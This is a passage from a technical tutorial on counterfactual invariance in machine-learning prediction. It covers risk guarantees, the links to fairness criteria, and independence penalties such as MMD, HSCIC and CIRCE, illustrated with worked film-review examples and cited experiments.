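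This argument works for any loss, including the share of wrong answers. It also shows that an invariant predictor's accuracy on held-out training data estimates its accuracy in every compatible domain, which is more than the theorem requires. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, call this property risk invariance. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, prove a version for data pooled from several sources, such as clinical notes from different hospitals, where the source is the spurious attribute.

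A trained model is usually only approximately invariant. For a binary attribute, Makar and colleagues bound how much this can increase the risk. They consider a balanced version of the data, in which label and attribute are independent, and measure how much the distribution of the model's features differs between the two attribute values. If the difference is at most $\tau$, the risk in any compatible domain exceeds the risk in the balanced data by less than $2\tau$. However, the bound assumes that the features determine the label exactly, which is false in the film example because the wording matches the rating only 75% of the time.

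### When the input causes the label

Nearly the same proof works for causal-direction problems with selection. Suppose a review's topic influences its helpfulness votes, and a site keeps reviews according to their votes and their sentiment. If sentiment has no influence on votes, then once we know the votes, the topic gives no further information about whether the site kept the review. The distribution of topics given votes is therefore the same under every selection rule.

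The argument requires pure spuriousness because it fails if sentiment influences votes. Suppose enthusiasts write longer reviews and voters like length. A review with a dull topic and many votes is then probably long, and so probably enthusiastic. Among reviews with the same number of votes, topic and sentiment are therefore related, so a site that favours enthusiastic reviews will have a different mix of topics.

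Confounding is harder to handle because the confounder influences the label directly. Let $U$ be the type of product. The best prediction from the topic alone averages over product types, so it can change when the mix of products changes. Veitch and colleagues rule this out by assuming

$$Y = g(X_Z^{\perp}) + \tilde{g}(U) + \xi, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\xi \mid X_Z^{\perp}] = 0.$$

In the paper's causal graph, $U$ is independent of $X_Z^{\perp}$, so the best invariant prediction is $g(X_Z^{\perp})$ plus a constant, the average of $\tilde{g}(U)$ over all reviews in the domain. A new mix of products could affect the prediction only through this constant, which equals the average label minus the average of $g(X_Z^{\perp})$. Compatible domains have the same average label, and a change in $U$ does not affect the topics, so the constant stays the same.

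Without additivity, an invariant predictor can lose accuracy when the mix of products changes. In one example, half of all reviews discuss price and half discuss durability, whatever the product. Clothing buyers find 80% of the durability reviews helpful and 20% of the price reviews, while book buyers have the opposite preference. Half of all reviews are then helpful under any mix of products, so the label frequencies never change. If the training data are 90% clothing, 74% of durability reviews are helpful, and the best invariant rule ignores sentiment and predicts "helpful" for durability and "unhelpful" for price. On a site that sells 90% books, only 26% of durability reviews are helpful, and the rule's accuracy drops from 74% to 26%.

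Additivity is a demanding assumption for binary labels. It requires the product type to raise or lower the chance of a helpful vote by the same number of percentage points for every topic. Logistic regression, the usual model for such labels, instead adds effects on the log-odds scale, so it generally violates this condition. The guarantee for confounded causal-direction problems is therefore the weakest of the three.

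### The break-even point

The film example shows when an invariant classifier beats an ordinary one. In the training data, genre agrees with the rating in 90% of reviews, and wording agrees with it in 75%. Seeing a comedy multiplies the odds of a good rating by $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and seeing favourable wording multiplies them by $0.75/0.25 = 3$. When the two disagree, genre outweighs wording, so the classifier with the lowest training error always follows genre. An invariant classifier can use only the wording.

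| Share of test reviews in which genre agrees with the rating | Ordinary classifier | Invariant classifier | Effect of invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 90% | 75% | −15 points |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | None |
| 50% (genre unrelated to rating) | 50% | 75% | +25 points |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | +65 points |

The two classifiers perform equally well when genre agrees with the rating in 75% of test reviews. If agreement falls only from 90% to 80%, the ordinary classifier still does better. Invariance helps only when the attribute becomes less reliable than the remaining information.

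Usually nobody knows the new rate of agreement in advance. The ordinary classifier's accuracy equals that rate, so its expected accuracy is the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the next site will either resemble the training site, with 90% agreement, or reverse the association, with 10%. The ordinary classifier has higher expected accuracy than the invariant one only if the chance of no change is above 81%. A developer for whom 10% accuracy would be a disaster should require a higher chance than this before choosing the ordinary classifier.

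Invariance also doesn't improve accuracy if the spurious association is weak in the training data. If genre had agreed with the rating in only 70% of training reviews, wording would have been the stronger evidence, and the ordinary classifier would also have based its predictions on wording. Both classifiers would then have scored 75% at every site.

The two classifiers still give different probabilities, though. For a review with favourable wording, the ordinary classifier puts the chance of a good rating at 87.5% if the film is a comedy and 56% if it is a horror film. At the test site, where genre agrees with the rating 10% of the time, the ordinary classifier's cross-entropy (lower is better) is 0.89, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always answering 50%. The invariant classifier's cross-entropy is 0.56. Invariance can therefore be worthwhile for a developer who needs trustworthy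 probabilities, even when it leaves the accuracy unchanged.

Unlabelled reviews from the test site can again change which classifier does better. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) proposes treating each pair of label and attribute as one combined label and using unlabelled data to estimate how often each pair occurs in the test domain. In the film example, 70% of comedy reviews have favourable wording at the training site and 30% at the test site. Good films get favourable wording 75% of the time and bad ones 25%, so the share $p$ of test-site comedies that are good must satisfy $0.75p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.30$, which gives $p = 10\%$. A classifier adjusted for this share predicts "bad" for comedies and, by the same reasoning, "good" for horror films. Its accuracy is 90%, against 75% for the invariant classifier.

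### The worst case

An analyst who has no idea how the association will change may prefer the predictor with the smallest worst-case loss. Writing $\mathcal{Q}$ for the set of domains compatible with the training data, this minimax predictor is

$$f_{\text{minimax}} = \arg\min_f \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X), Y)].$$

Veitch and colleagues show in Theorem 4.4 that the best invariant predictor is not minimax in general. It is minimax if the conditions of the earlier guarantee hold, the association is purely spurious, and the data satisfy overlap. Overlap means that every attribute value that occurs does so with at least two labels.

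In the film example, one of the compatible domains is a site where genre and rating are unrelated. Genre doesn't help there, and no classifier can score above 75%, so no classifier can have a worst-case accuracy above 75%. The classifier that uses wording reaches 75% in every domain, so it has the best possible worst-case accuracy. Feder and colleagues state the general version of this result for accuracy in anti-causal problems where the unaffected part carries all the information about the label.

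Overlap ensures that sampling can break the association between genre and quality. A sampling rule can only keep or drop existing reviews, so if the pool contained no bad comedies, every comedy would be good at every site, and a predictor that ignored genre would discard perfectly reliable information.

The worst case includes complete reversals of the association, which may be unrealistic. If genre agreed with the rating in 80% to 90% of reviews at every site a company could serve, a classifier that followed genre would always be at least 80% accurate, and the invariant classifier would be worse at every site. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) similarly criticises methods that look for invariance across environments for being typically conservative in a new environment, because they drop features that are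 predictive but vary. The paper examines whether an estimator could move smoothly between the invariant solution and the most predictive one.

### What invariance gives up

When the association is not purely spurious, an invariant predictor can lose accuracy in every domain. We can show this by adding a third feature to the film example, $W = Y \text{ AND } Z$, which is 1 for good comedies and 0 for all other films. We can think of $W$ as the name of an actor who appears in every good comedy and in no other film. The input is now $X = (C, Z, W)$.

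A sensible rule uses the actor for comedies and the wording for horror films. Among comedies, the actor's presence reveals the rating with certainty. Among horror films, the wording is right 75% of the time. Half the films are comedies at both the training site and the test site, so the rule scores

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 75\% = 87.5\%$$

at both, and at any other site with equally many comedies and horror films.

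The rule isn't invariant to genre. When a good comedy has a review with unfavourable wording, the actor's name leads the rule to predict "good". If the film had been a horror film, the actor would not have been in it, and the rule would have predicted "bad" from the wording.

No invariant predictor can match this rule. If we change the genre of any film to horror, its input becomes $(C, 0, 0)$, whatever its rating. An invariant predictor must make the same prediction for the original review and the horror version, so its prediction can depend only on $C$. The best invariant predictor is again the one that uses wording, with 75% accuracy.

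| Classifier | Training site | Test site |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest training error | 95% | 55% |
| Best invariant (wording only) | 75% | 75% |
| Actor for comedies, wording for horror | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The classifier with the lowest training error also uses the actor for comedies, but it labels every horror film bad, which is right 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. An invariant classifier avoids this mistake but can't use the actor's name, which was useful at both sites.

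If the share of comedies varies, the third rule's accuracy is 75% plus a quarter of that share, so the rule beats the invariant predictor wherever there are any comedies and matches it where there are none.

This kind of loss is common. Fawkes and Evans show that in almost all discrete causal models, an invariant predictor cannot use any variable that $Z$ influences. Puli and colleagues construct another case, in which a feature agrees with the label 90% of the time for half of the attribute's values and is pure noise for the other half, like a detail in a photograph that shows up only in daylight. If half the photographs are dark, a predictor that knows the lighting can use the detail when it is visible and reach 70% accuracy. An invariant predictor has to ignore the detail and does no better than chance.

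Puli and colleagues therefore propose a weaker requirement. They first weight the training examples by $P(Y)/P(Y \mid Z)$, which makes the label and attribute independent. In the film example, a good comedy gets a weight of 0.56 and a bad one a weight of 5. They then require that the attribute add no information about the label, given the features, in the weighted data. A predictor built on such features never does worse than one that ignores the input on any domain in the family. In the film example with the actor, the full input meets the requirement because it already contains the genre, and the best classifier on the weighted data is the 87.5% rule.

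Weighting alone is not enough if the input mixes the label and the attribute without revealing the attribute. If a feature equals the label minus the attribute, plus noise, its relationship with the label changes when the association between label and attribute changes. A model trained on the weighted data may rely on that feature and predict worse than a model that ignores the input.

Whether the third rule is better depends on how much we trust the actor to keep making good comedies and nothing else. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) proves that if the distribution of the label given a chosen set of features stays the same, and almost anything else may change, the best predictor from that set is worst-case optimal. So if we trust only the relationship between wording and the label to stay the same, the wording classifier is the right choice. The proof doesn't settle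 which predictor is best for narrower sets of changes, where other features may stay useful.

It is uncertain how often real associations are purely spurious. *Beyond Invariance* suggests that purely spurious associations are common in benchmarks that measure worst-group accuracy, because earlier work removed these benchmarks' spurious correlations by balancing the data. But these benchmarks are a poor sample of practical problems.

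### Shifts outside the guarantee

The guarantee can fail even for a predictor that satisfies counterfactual invariance exactly. The simplest reason is a change in label frequencies. At site D from the previous section, 80% of ratings are good. The wording classifier still scores 75% there, but a predictor that always answers "good" is also invariant and scores 80%.

In anti-causal problems such a change is fairly easy to correct. The accuracy within each label carries over to the new site, so a developer who knows the new label frequencies can calculate the new average accuracy. Puli and colleagues also show how to retrain for the new site by giving each training example the weight $P_{\text{new}}(Y)/P_{\text{train}}(Y)$, which here is 1.6 for good ratings and 0.4 for bad ones.

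A change in label frequencies is easy to overlook when the association changes too. Tan and colleagues describe a model that detects mentions of substance abuse in notes from two hospitals. One hospital selected its training notes so that such mentions were frequent, and later switches to its ordinary flow of notes. They suppose that the second hospital stays the same. If each hospital also supplies the same share of notes as before, mentions become rarer overall. Their guarantee assumes constant label frequencies, so it doesn't cover this case. In their other example, mentions of patients' goals of care become rarer at one source and more common at the other, so the overall frequency can stay constant.

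A change in the mechanism that links the input and the label does more damage. Suppose the users of a new site are fond of irony, and their wording agrees with their ratings only 55% of the time. The invariant classifier then scores 55%. If genre still agrees with the rating 90% of the time at that site, the ordinary classifier scores 90%, which is 35 points higher. The same thing happens in causal-direction problems when voters at the new site care about different topics. Invariance to $Z$ does not help in these cases, because the change affects the part of the input that the predictor relies on.

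Invariance to one attribute also gives no protection against another that wasn't specified. Suppose reviews written on a phone end with a standard line, and phone users happened to give high ratings in the training data, so the line agrees with the rating 90% of the time. Genre has no effect on the line, so the line is part of $X_Z^{\perp}$, and the best genre-invariant classifier will follow it. If the association reverses at the next site, that classifier will be right only 10% of the time, though it will still pass every test that changes the genre.

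The last problem is that $Z$ and the unaffected part of the input can be dependent because they share a cause that the graphs of Veitch and colleagues leave out. Suppose the type of fan also affects how people write. Wording agrees with the rating in 90% of reviews by fans of romantic comedies but in only 60% of reviews by horror fans, who often complain about films they enjoyed. If there are equal numbers of each type of fan, the wording classifier is 75% accurate. At a site where 90% of the reviewers are horror fans, its accuracy is 63%, even though changing a film's genre would never change the classifier's prediction.

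This dependence also explains why the training method of Veitch and colleagues can discard too much. The method enforces a statistical independence that a truly invariant predictor would no longer satisfy. Tan and colleagues add that a common cause of the label and the unaffected part has the opposite effect, so the estimate of the unaffected part keeps too much, including information about the attribute. They also doubt that the two kinds of information can always be separated in text, since the same words may indicate both the label and the source.

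## Training with independence penalties

A film site usually knows the genre of every film reviewed but has only one version of each review, so a developer can't directly check whether a predictor is counterfactually invariant. But the developer can work out which statistical patterns every invariant predictor must show in ordinary data, and add a penalty to the training loss for departures from them. The right pattern depends on the causal graph, and penalizing departures from the wrong one can reduce accuracy without producing invariance.

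### From the graph to a condition

Veitch and colleagues derive the conditions in Theorem 3.2. An invariant predictor uses only $X_Z^{\perp}$, the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect, so if $X_Z^{\perp}$ is independent of $Z$, the prediction is too. Whether $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$ are independent depends on the causal graph.

Association travels along the paths of a causal graph, whichever way the arrows point. Knowing the value of a variable blocks a path if that variable is a link in a chain ($A \to B \to C$) or a common cause ($A \leftarrow B \to C$). But a common effect ($A \to B \leftarrow C$) blocks the path until we learn its value. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated faults. But if we know that a car won't start, finding petrol in the tank makes a flat battery more likely.

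In the anti-causal graph, the label causes $X_Z^{\perp}$, so every path from $X_Z^{\perp}$ to $Z$ begins by going back to the label:

$$X_Z^{\perp} \leftarrow Y \leftarrow U \to Z, \qquad X_Z^{\perp} \leftarrow Y \to S \leftarrow Z.$$

$U$ is the confounder and $S$ the sampling rule, whose value we know because every training example passed it. The label is a chain link on the first path and a common cause on the second, so knowing it blocks both. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies

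$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y.$$

Among reviews with the same rating, its predictions have the same distribution for comedies as for horror films.

In the causal-direction graph with confounding but no selection, the arrow between the label and $X_Z^{\perp}$ is reversed:

$$X_Z^{\perp} \to Y \leftarrow U \to Z, \qquad X_Z^{\perp} \to Y \leftarrow X_{Y \wedge Z} \leftarrow Z.$$

The label is now a common effect on both paths and blocks them unless we condition on it, so the required independence is $f(X) \perp Z$. Conditioning on the label would be a mistake because it can make topic and sentiment related among reviews with equal votes, although they are unrelated overall. If a review on a dull topic has many helpful votes, the product is probably of a type whose buyers vote generously, and reviews of that type may also be more cheerful.

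With selection but no confounding, the path is $X_Z^{\perp} \to Y \to S \leftarrow Z$. Conditioning on $S$ opens this path, and conditioning on $Y$ closes it. However, conditioning on $Y$ would also open the path through $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, so the theorem also assumes that the association is purely spurious, which removes that path. The condition is then $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, as in the anti-causal case.

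The theorem does not cover causal-direction problems with both confounding and selection. Selection opens a path unless we condition on the label, but with confounding, conditioning on the label opens another path, so in general neither independence condition holds.

Fawkes and Evans give a more general rule. An invariant predictor satisfies $f(X) \perp Z \mid A$ for every valid adjustment set $A$, meaning a set of variables for which

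$$P(f(X(z))) = \int P(f(X) \mid a, z)\, P(a)\, da.$$

A valid adjustment set blocks every path in the graph between $Z$ and the prediction except those that follow the arrows from $Z$, and it contains nothing downstream of the variables on those paths. The rule reproduces the conditions of Veitch and colleagues, doesn't require $Z$ to be discrete, and applies to graphs that their theorem doesn't cover. In the earlier case where the type of fan affects the genre, the rating and the style of writing, the rating and the type of fan together form a valid adjustment set, but the rating alone does not. A site that records both can therefore penalise dependence between the prediction and the genre among reviews with the same rating by the same type of fan.

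### What the wrong condition does

In the running film example, the invariant predictor follows the wording $C$, which agrees with the rating in 75% of reviews. It passes the conditional test, because 75% of good films and 25% of bad ones get favourable wording in both genres. It fails the marginal test. In the training data 90% of comedies are good, so the predictor outputs "good" for

$$0.9 \times 75\% + 0.1 \times 25\% = 70\%$$

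of comedies, and by the same calculation for 30% of horror films. A penalty on the marginal difference would push training away from this predictor, although it never uses genre.

A predictor that exactly meets the marginal condition can score at most 56% on the training data. One predictor that reaches 56% follows the wording for comedies. For horror films, it predicts "good" for all reviews with favourable wording and a random four-sevenths of those with unfavourable wording, which raises the share of "good" predictions to 70%, the same as for comedies. This rule loses most of the information in the wording and still depends on genre. It scores 79% at the test site, but only because most horror films there are good and its errors on horror films lean towards "good".

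### Fairness criteria

The same conditions appear in research on fair prediction, where $Z$ is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions in every group, or $f(X) \perp Z$. Equalised odds requires these rates to be equal across groups among people with the same true label, or $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. Since counterfactual fairness is equivalent to counterfactual invariance, Theorem 3.2 implies that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity or equalised odds, depending on the causal structure. Veitch and colleagues suggest treating counterfactual fairness as fundamental and using the causal graph to choose the group criterion, but they leave open whether this is ethically sound.

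Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, add a third criterion, calibration. It requires that people with the same prediction have the same chance of a positive label in every group, or $Y \perp Z \mid f(X)$. They match each criterion to a way in which data become biased:

| Source of bias | Example | Equivalent group criterion |
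|---|---|---|
| Measurement error in the label | Race affects whether police record a crime, but not whether a person commits one | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Sick people and people at wealthier hospitals are more likely to have laboratory tests | Equalised odds |
| Selection on the predictors | A bank has data only on people whose finances and group led them to become customers | Calibration |

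Saying that a group criterion is equivalent to counterfactual fairness goes beyond Theorem 3.2 and requires stronger assumptions. The association must be purely spurious, the protected attribute must not share a cause with the label or the input, and causal effects must not cancel exactly. Without such assumptions, a predictor can satisfy a group criterion and still fail counterfactual fairness.

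A predictor can satisfy one of these criteria and violate others. The wording predictor satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity, and it is badly calibrated across genres. When it predicts "good", it is right for 96% of comedies but 25% of horror films.

Anthis and Veitch also prove that the counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest training risk has the lowest risk of all predictors in a target population without the selection effect. For selection on the label, the label frequencies must also stay the same. They dispute the common view that fairness must reduce accuracy, because it is based on accuracy on the training distribution, which may itself be the product of biased sampling. Their result goes further than the guarantee in the previous section, which compared invariant predictors only with each other, but it covers only a target without any selection. There is no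 comparable result for measurement error, because the training labels themselves are wrong.

Even if the graph is right, it can be unclear in practice what changing $Z$ means. Anthis and Veitch take the case of Bob, a Black defendant whom a court assesses for his risk of reoffending, and ask what it would mean for him to be white. He might have been born to white parents, or his parents might have been born to white parents, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Each version changes different parts of his record. Anthis and Veitch don't try to settle which version to use, so an analyst who uses a protected attribute as $Z$ has to choose one.

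### The training objective

Once the condition is known, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)] + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}(f),$$

where the penalty is zero if the condition holds and the weight $\lambda$ sets its strength. Veitch and colleagues measure departures with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_{\omega \in \Omega} \big( \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P}[\omega(a)] - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim Q}[\omega(b)] \big).$$

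It is the largest difference in averages that any function $\omega$ in a class $\Omega$ can find between them. The usual class comes from a kernel $k(a,b)$, a measure of similarity that is 1 when $a = b$ and falls towards zero as they move apart. If we limit the size of the functions, the search for the best one has an exact solution:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)],$$

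where $a, a'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $b, b'$ from $Q$. The value is large when outputs within each group resemble each other more than they resemble outputs in the other group. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

For binary $Y$ and $Z$, the marginal penalty is the MMD between the predictions for $Z=0$ and those for $Z=1$. The conditional penalty is the sum of the same MMD computed separately for each label. The table gives squared values for the film example, with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 applied to predictions of 0 or 1.

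| Predictor | Training accuracy | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | 90% | 0.79 | 1.57 |
| Wording | 75% | 0.13 | 0 |
| Best under the marginal condition | 56% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Always "good" | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The developer estimates the penalty on each minibatch, the small set of examples used for each update of the model. Veitch and colleagues trained the language model BERT this way, computing the penalty from the logarithms of its predicted probabilities, with minibatches of 1,024 examples and penalty weights from 0 to 128. They chose MMD for concreteness, but other ways of enforcing independence should also work, such as training a second model to guess $Z$ from the predictions and penalising the first model when the second succeeds.

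The conditional penalty needs large minibatches because it splits the data by label. In the film data, only 5% of reviews concern bad comedies, so a minibatch of 64 contains about three of them. Even for the wording predictor, chance alone will typically make the share of "good" predictions among these three differ by about 25 percentage points from the share among bad horror films. In a minibatch of 1,024, the typical difference is about 6 points.

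### Weighting the data first

For anti-causal problems, Makar and colleagues avoid the split by using the same weights as Puli and colleagues, $u = P(Y)/P(Y \mid Z)$, which make label and attribute independent. In the weighted film data, half the films in each genre are good, and the wording predictor outputs "good" for half of each. It now passes the marginal test, so a single comparison between genres is enough. The objective is

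$$\min_{h,\phi} \sum_i u_i\, \ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)), y_i\big) + \alpha\, \widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u,$$

where $\phi$ produces features of the input, $h$ turns them into a prediction, and the last term is the weighted MMD between the features of the two attribute groups.

Makar and colleagues argue that both the weights and the penalty are necessary. Without weights, the marginal penalty conflicts with the graph and biases the model. Weighting alone would remove the dependence if data were unlimited, but with finite data a few heavily weighted examples make the result unstable. The penalty reduces this instability.

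For a linear model, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average input with $Z=0$ and the average input with $Z=1$ in the weighted data. If the MMD is at most $\tau$, the part of the model's coefficient vector that lies along $\Delta$ can't be longer than $\tau / \lVert\Delta\rVert$. The penalty therefore shrinks the coefficient vector only in the direction that distinguishes the attribute values. This can help even when the training data contain no spurious association. In an experiment with photographs of land birds and water birds, the penalty improved predictions even though the backgrounds in training were unrelated to the type of bird.

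Their medical experiment compares the options on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the spurious attribute. The researchers created a strong association by removing healthy women from the training data until 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

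| Training method | Test data with the same association | Test data in which half of each sex has pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Weights and marginal MMD | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Marginal MMD, no weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional MMD, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Compared with using the weights alone, adding the penalty raised performance on the shifted data by 0.06 and lowered it by about 0.01 on the original distribution. The model trained with the unweighted marginal penalty performed similarly on the two test sets but was mediocre on both. The conditional penalty also did poorly, although it suits the graph, and Makar and colleagues suspect that small minibatches are the cause. The results are averages over only five runs, and the result for ordinary training is particularly uncertain, with a standard error of more than 0.06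 on both test sets.

The method as described handles a binary attribute. With $m$ categories, it needs an MMD term for each of the $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, or another measure of dependence. Makar and colleagues suggest that their results extend to other graphs whenever the association is purely spurious. This holds for causal-direction problems with selection, where the weights undo the sampling rule. It can fail with confounding, because the weights depend on both the label and the attribute. They therefore act as a new sampling rule, which can make topic and sentiment dependent where they were independent before.

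### HSCIC and a sufficient condition

Splitting the data by label is impossible when the label is a continuous quantity such as a price or an angle. Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, use a measure that works for numbers, categories and combinations of them, the Hilbert-Schmidt Conditional Independence Criterion (HSCIC). It represents a distribution by its kernel mean embedding $\mu$, the average of the kernel functions centred on its points. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian, different distributions always have different embeddings. For a prediction $\hat{Y}$, variables $V$ and a conditioning set $A$, the criterion at $A=a$ is

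$$\mathrm{HSCIC}(a) = \big\lVert \mu_{\hat{Y},V \mid A=a} - \mu_{\hat{Y} \mid A=a} \otimes \mu_{V \mid A=a} \big\rVert .$$

The first term represents the joint distribution of $\hat{Y}$ and $V$, and the second represents the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. The criterion is zero for almost every $a$ exactly when $\hat{Y} \perp V \mid A$. The training objective is the loss plus this criterion weighted by $\gamma$.

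Quinzan and colleagues also strengthen the theory. The conditions in Theorem 3.2 are necessary for invariance but don't guarantee it. Quinzan and colleagues look for a condition that does, although their definition of invariance is slightly weaker. It requires that, for an example with given observed values $W$, the distribution of the prediction would be the same under every setting of $Z$. Suppose that $A$ is a valid adjustment set for the effect of $Z$ and $W$ together on the true label. Suppose also that the observed values determine the unobserved noise behind the variables in $W$ other than $Z$. Then any predictor with

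$$\hat{Y} \perp (Z, W) \mid A$$

is counterfactually invariant in this sense. Quinzan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about noise is strong and untestable, but argue that any guarantee from observational data needs something comparable.

The condition is also much stricter than the one in Theorem 3.2, because the prediction must be independent of the other observed variables as well as $Z$. If a predictor is a fixed function of inputs drawn from $Z$, $W$ and $A$, then to meet the condition exactly it can depend only on $A$. A developer could get such a predictor without any penalty by training on $A$ alone.

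Results on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds a threshold, are consistent with this. Quinzan and colleagues required invariance to gender and age and assumed a causal graph for the other variables. With a penalty weight high enough to make the predictions almost invariant, the model was about as accurate as one that used only variables unaffected by gender and age. The advantage of the penalty is that a lower weight can keep some of the information in the affected variables, although the predictions are then less invariant. On synthetic data, training with the penalty gave both lower error and less dependence on $Z$ than a method that first subtracts the estimated effect of $Z$ from each variable. The penalty also worked for attributes with 10 and 50 dimensions.

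These experiments measure dependence on $Z$ by the variance of counterfactuals (VCF). The researchers set $Z$ to many different values for each example, compute the variance of the resulting predictions, and average these variances across examples. Computing VCF exactly requires the true structural equations, which are known only for simulated data. Quinzan and colleagues estimated the equations for the Adult dataset, so the accuracy of the measured invariance there depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

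### CIRCE

Training with HSCIC takes a lot of computation. The embeddings in its formula come from regressions on the conditioning variables, and the regressions that involve the prediction must be repeated at every step because the prediction changes as the model learns. A minibatch may also hold too few examples for a good regression. Pogodin and colleagues designed the penalty mentioned earlier, CIRCE (Conditional Independence Regression Covariance), to avoid these repeated regressions.

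CIRCE uses a result from 1980 by the statistician J. J. Daudin. Features $\phi(X)$ are independent of $Z$ given $Y$ if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ g(\phi(X)) \big( h(Z,Y) - \mathbb{E}[h(Z,Y) \mid Y] \big) \Big] = 0$$

for all functions $g$ and $h$ with finite variance. The expression in the inner brackets is a residual, the part of $h(Z,Y)$ that the label doesn't predict. It doesn't involve the model, so a single regression before training is enough. The procedure has four steps:

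1. Set aside some examples and use them to regress kernel features of $Z$ on $Y$. Choose the settings of the regression by leave-one-out error, the average error on each point when the regression is fitted to the others.
2. For each minibatch, use this regression to predict the features of $Z$ from the labels, and subtract the predictions to get residuals.
3. Measure the dependence between the model's features and the residuals. For a minibatch of $B$ examples the estimate is $\frac{1}{B(B-1)} \mathrm{Tr}\big(K_{\phi}(K_Y \odot K_Z^c)\big)$. The matrices $K_{\phi}$ and $K_Y$ contain the similarities between examples in features and labels, $K_Z^c$ contains the products of their residuals, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry.
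4. Multiply the result by a weight $\gamma$, add it to the prediction loss and update the model.

The film example shows why residuals work. Among good films, 90% are comedies, so the residual of $Z$ is $+0.1$ for a comedy and $-0.9$ for a horror film. The wording predictor outputs 1 for 75% of both, and its average product with the residual is

$$0.9 \times 0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.75 \times (-0.9) = 0.$$

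The genre predictor outputs 1 only for comedies, so its average is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the penalty is positive.

With $M$ points set aside, a Gaussian kernel and a smooth relationship between $Y$ and $Z$, the error of the estimate shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{B} + 1/M^{1/4}$. The hard part of the problem, learning how $Z$ varies with $Y$, depends only on $M$, so small minibatches do less damage. The other penalties divide the work differently:

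| Penalty | Suitable $Y$ and $Z$ | Before training | In each minibatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional MMD | Few categories | Nothing | Compare groups separately for each label |
| Weighted marginal MMD | Few categories | Estimate weights | One comparison between groups |
| HSCIC | Any type | One regression | Two regressions |
| Generalised covariance measure | Continuous | One regression | One regression |
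| CIRCE | Continuous, fairly few dimensions | One regression | No regressions |

The generalised covariance measure predicts $Z$ and the model's features from the label, then measures the correlation between the two sets of residuals. It uses $Z$ itself rather than kernel features of $Z$, so it can miss nonlinear dependence.

Pogodin and colleagues compared the last three penalties on synthetic data. In two problems with one-dimensional variables, all three reduced the VCF from about 0.2 to less than 0.00001. The squared error rose from 0.0002 to 0.20 in the first problem and from 0.03 to 1.17 in the second. The data had unit variance, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. Invariance therefore apparently removed everything useful from the predictor in the second problem. The methods differed more in higher dimensions. When $Y$ had 20 dimensions, HSCIC failed completely,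 and the generalised covariance measure lost more accuracy than CIRCE at the same level of invariance.

In the image experiments, the spurious attribute predicted the label in training but not in the test. One task was to find a shape's vertical position when its horizontal position was correlated with it. When the two positions were linearly related, CIRCE and the generalised covariance measure did about equally well, and both did better than HSCIC. When the relationship was nonlinear, CIRCE did best, and the generalised covariance measure did poorly because its residuals were uncorrelated with the position visible to the model. The other task was to estimate the camera angle in photographs of faces under varying light, where CIRCE did slightly better than HSCIC. Setting aside only 5,898 examples was enough for a training set of almost 590,000 shape images, and using the same examples again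 in training made hardly any difference.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The advantage on faces was for the best penalty weight, which the researchers could identify because they had data from the shifted distribution. A developer normally doesn't have such data, and ordinary validation data can't replace them because they contain the same spurious association as the training data. In the film example, the genre predictor would have 90% accuracy on validation data and the wording predictor 75%, so a developer who chose the weight by validation accuracy would set it close to zero.

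Makar and colleagues choose the penalty weight in two steps. For each candidate weight, they compute the weighted MMD on several validation sets and discard the model if the values differ significantly from zero in a t-test at the 5% level. From the remaining models, they choose the one with the best weighted validation performance. The first step is necessary because a model can overfit the penalty, which makes the MMD smaller on training data than on new data. However, small validation sets rarely give significant results, so a model that depends on $Z$ may pass the test.

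The weights also matter in the second step. In the weighted film data, the genre predictor is right 50% of the time and the wording predictor 75%, so selecting by weighted validation accuracy picks the wording predictor without any reviews from a new site. This selection method relies on the same causal assumptions as the training method and needs enough examples of the rare combinations. If the validation set has only ten bad comedies, they make up a quarter of the weighted score.

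Quinzan and colleagues hold that data can't determine the weight, because it depends on how much accuracy the developer is willing to give up. They suggest training a model without the penalty, choosing a tolerable drop in accuracy, such as five points, and searching for the largest weight that stays within it. This method is simple and limits the drop in accuracy, but the resulting model may be far from invariant. In the film example, full invariance lowers accuracy on the training distribution by 15 points, so a tolerance of five would rule out the wording predictor. A developer who expects the association to reverse should accept a larger drop than one who expects it to weaken slightly.

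### How training can fail

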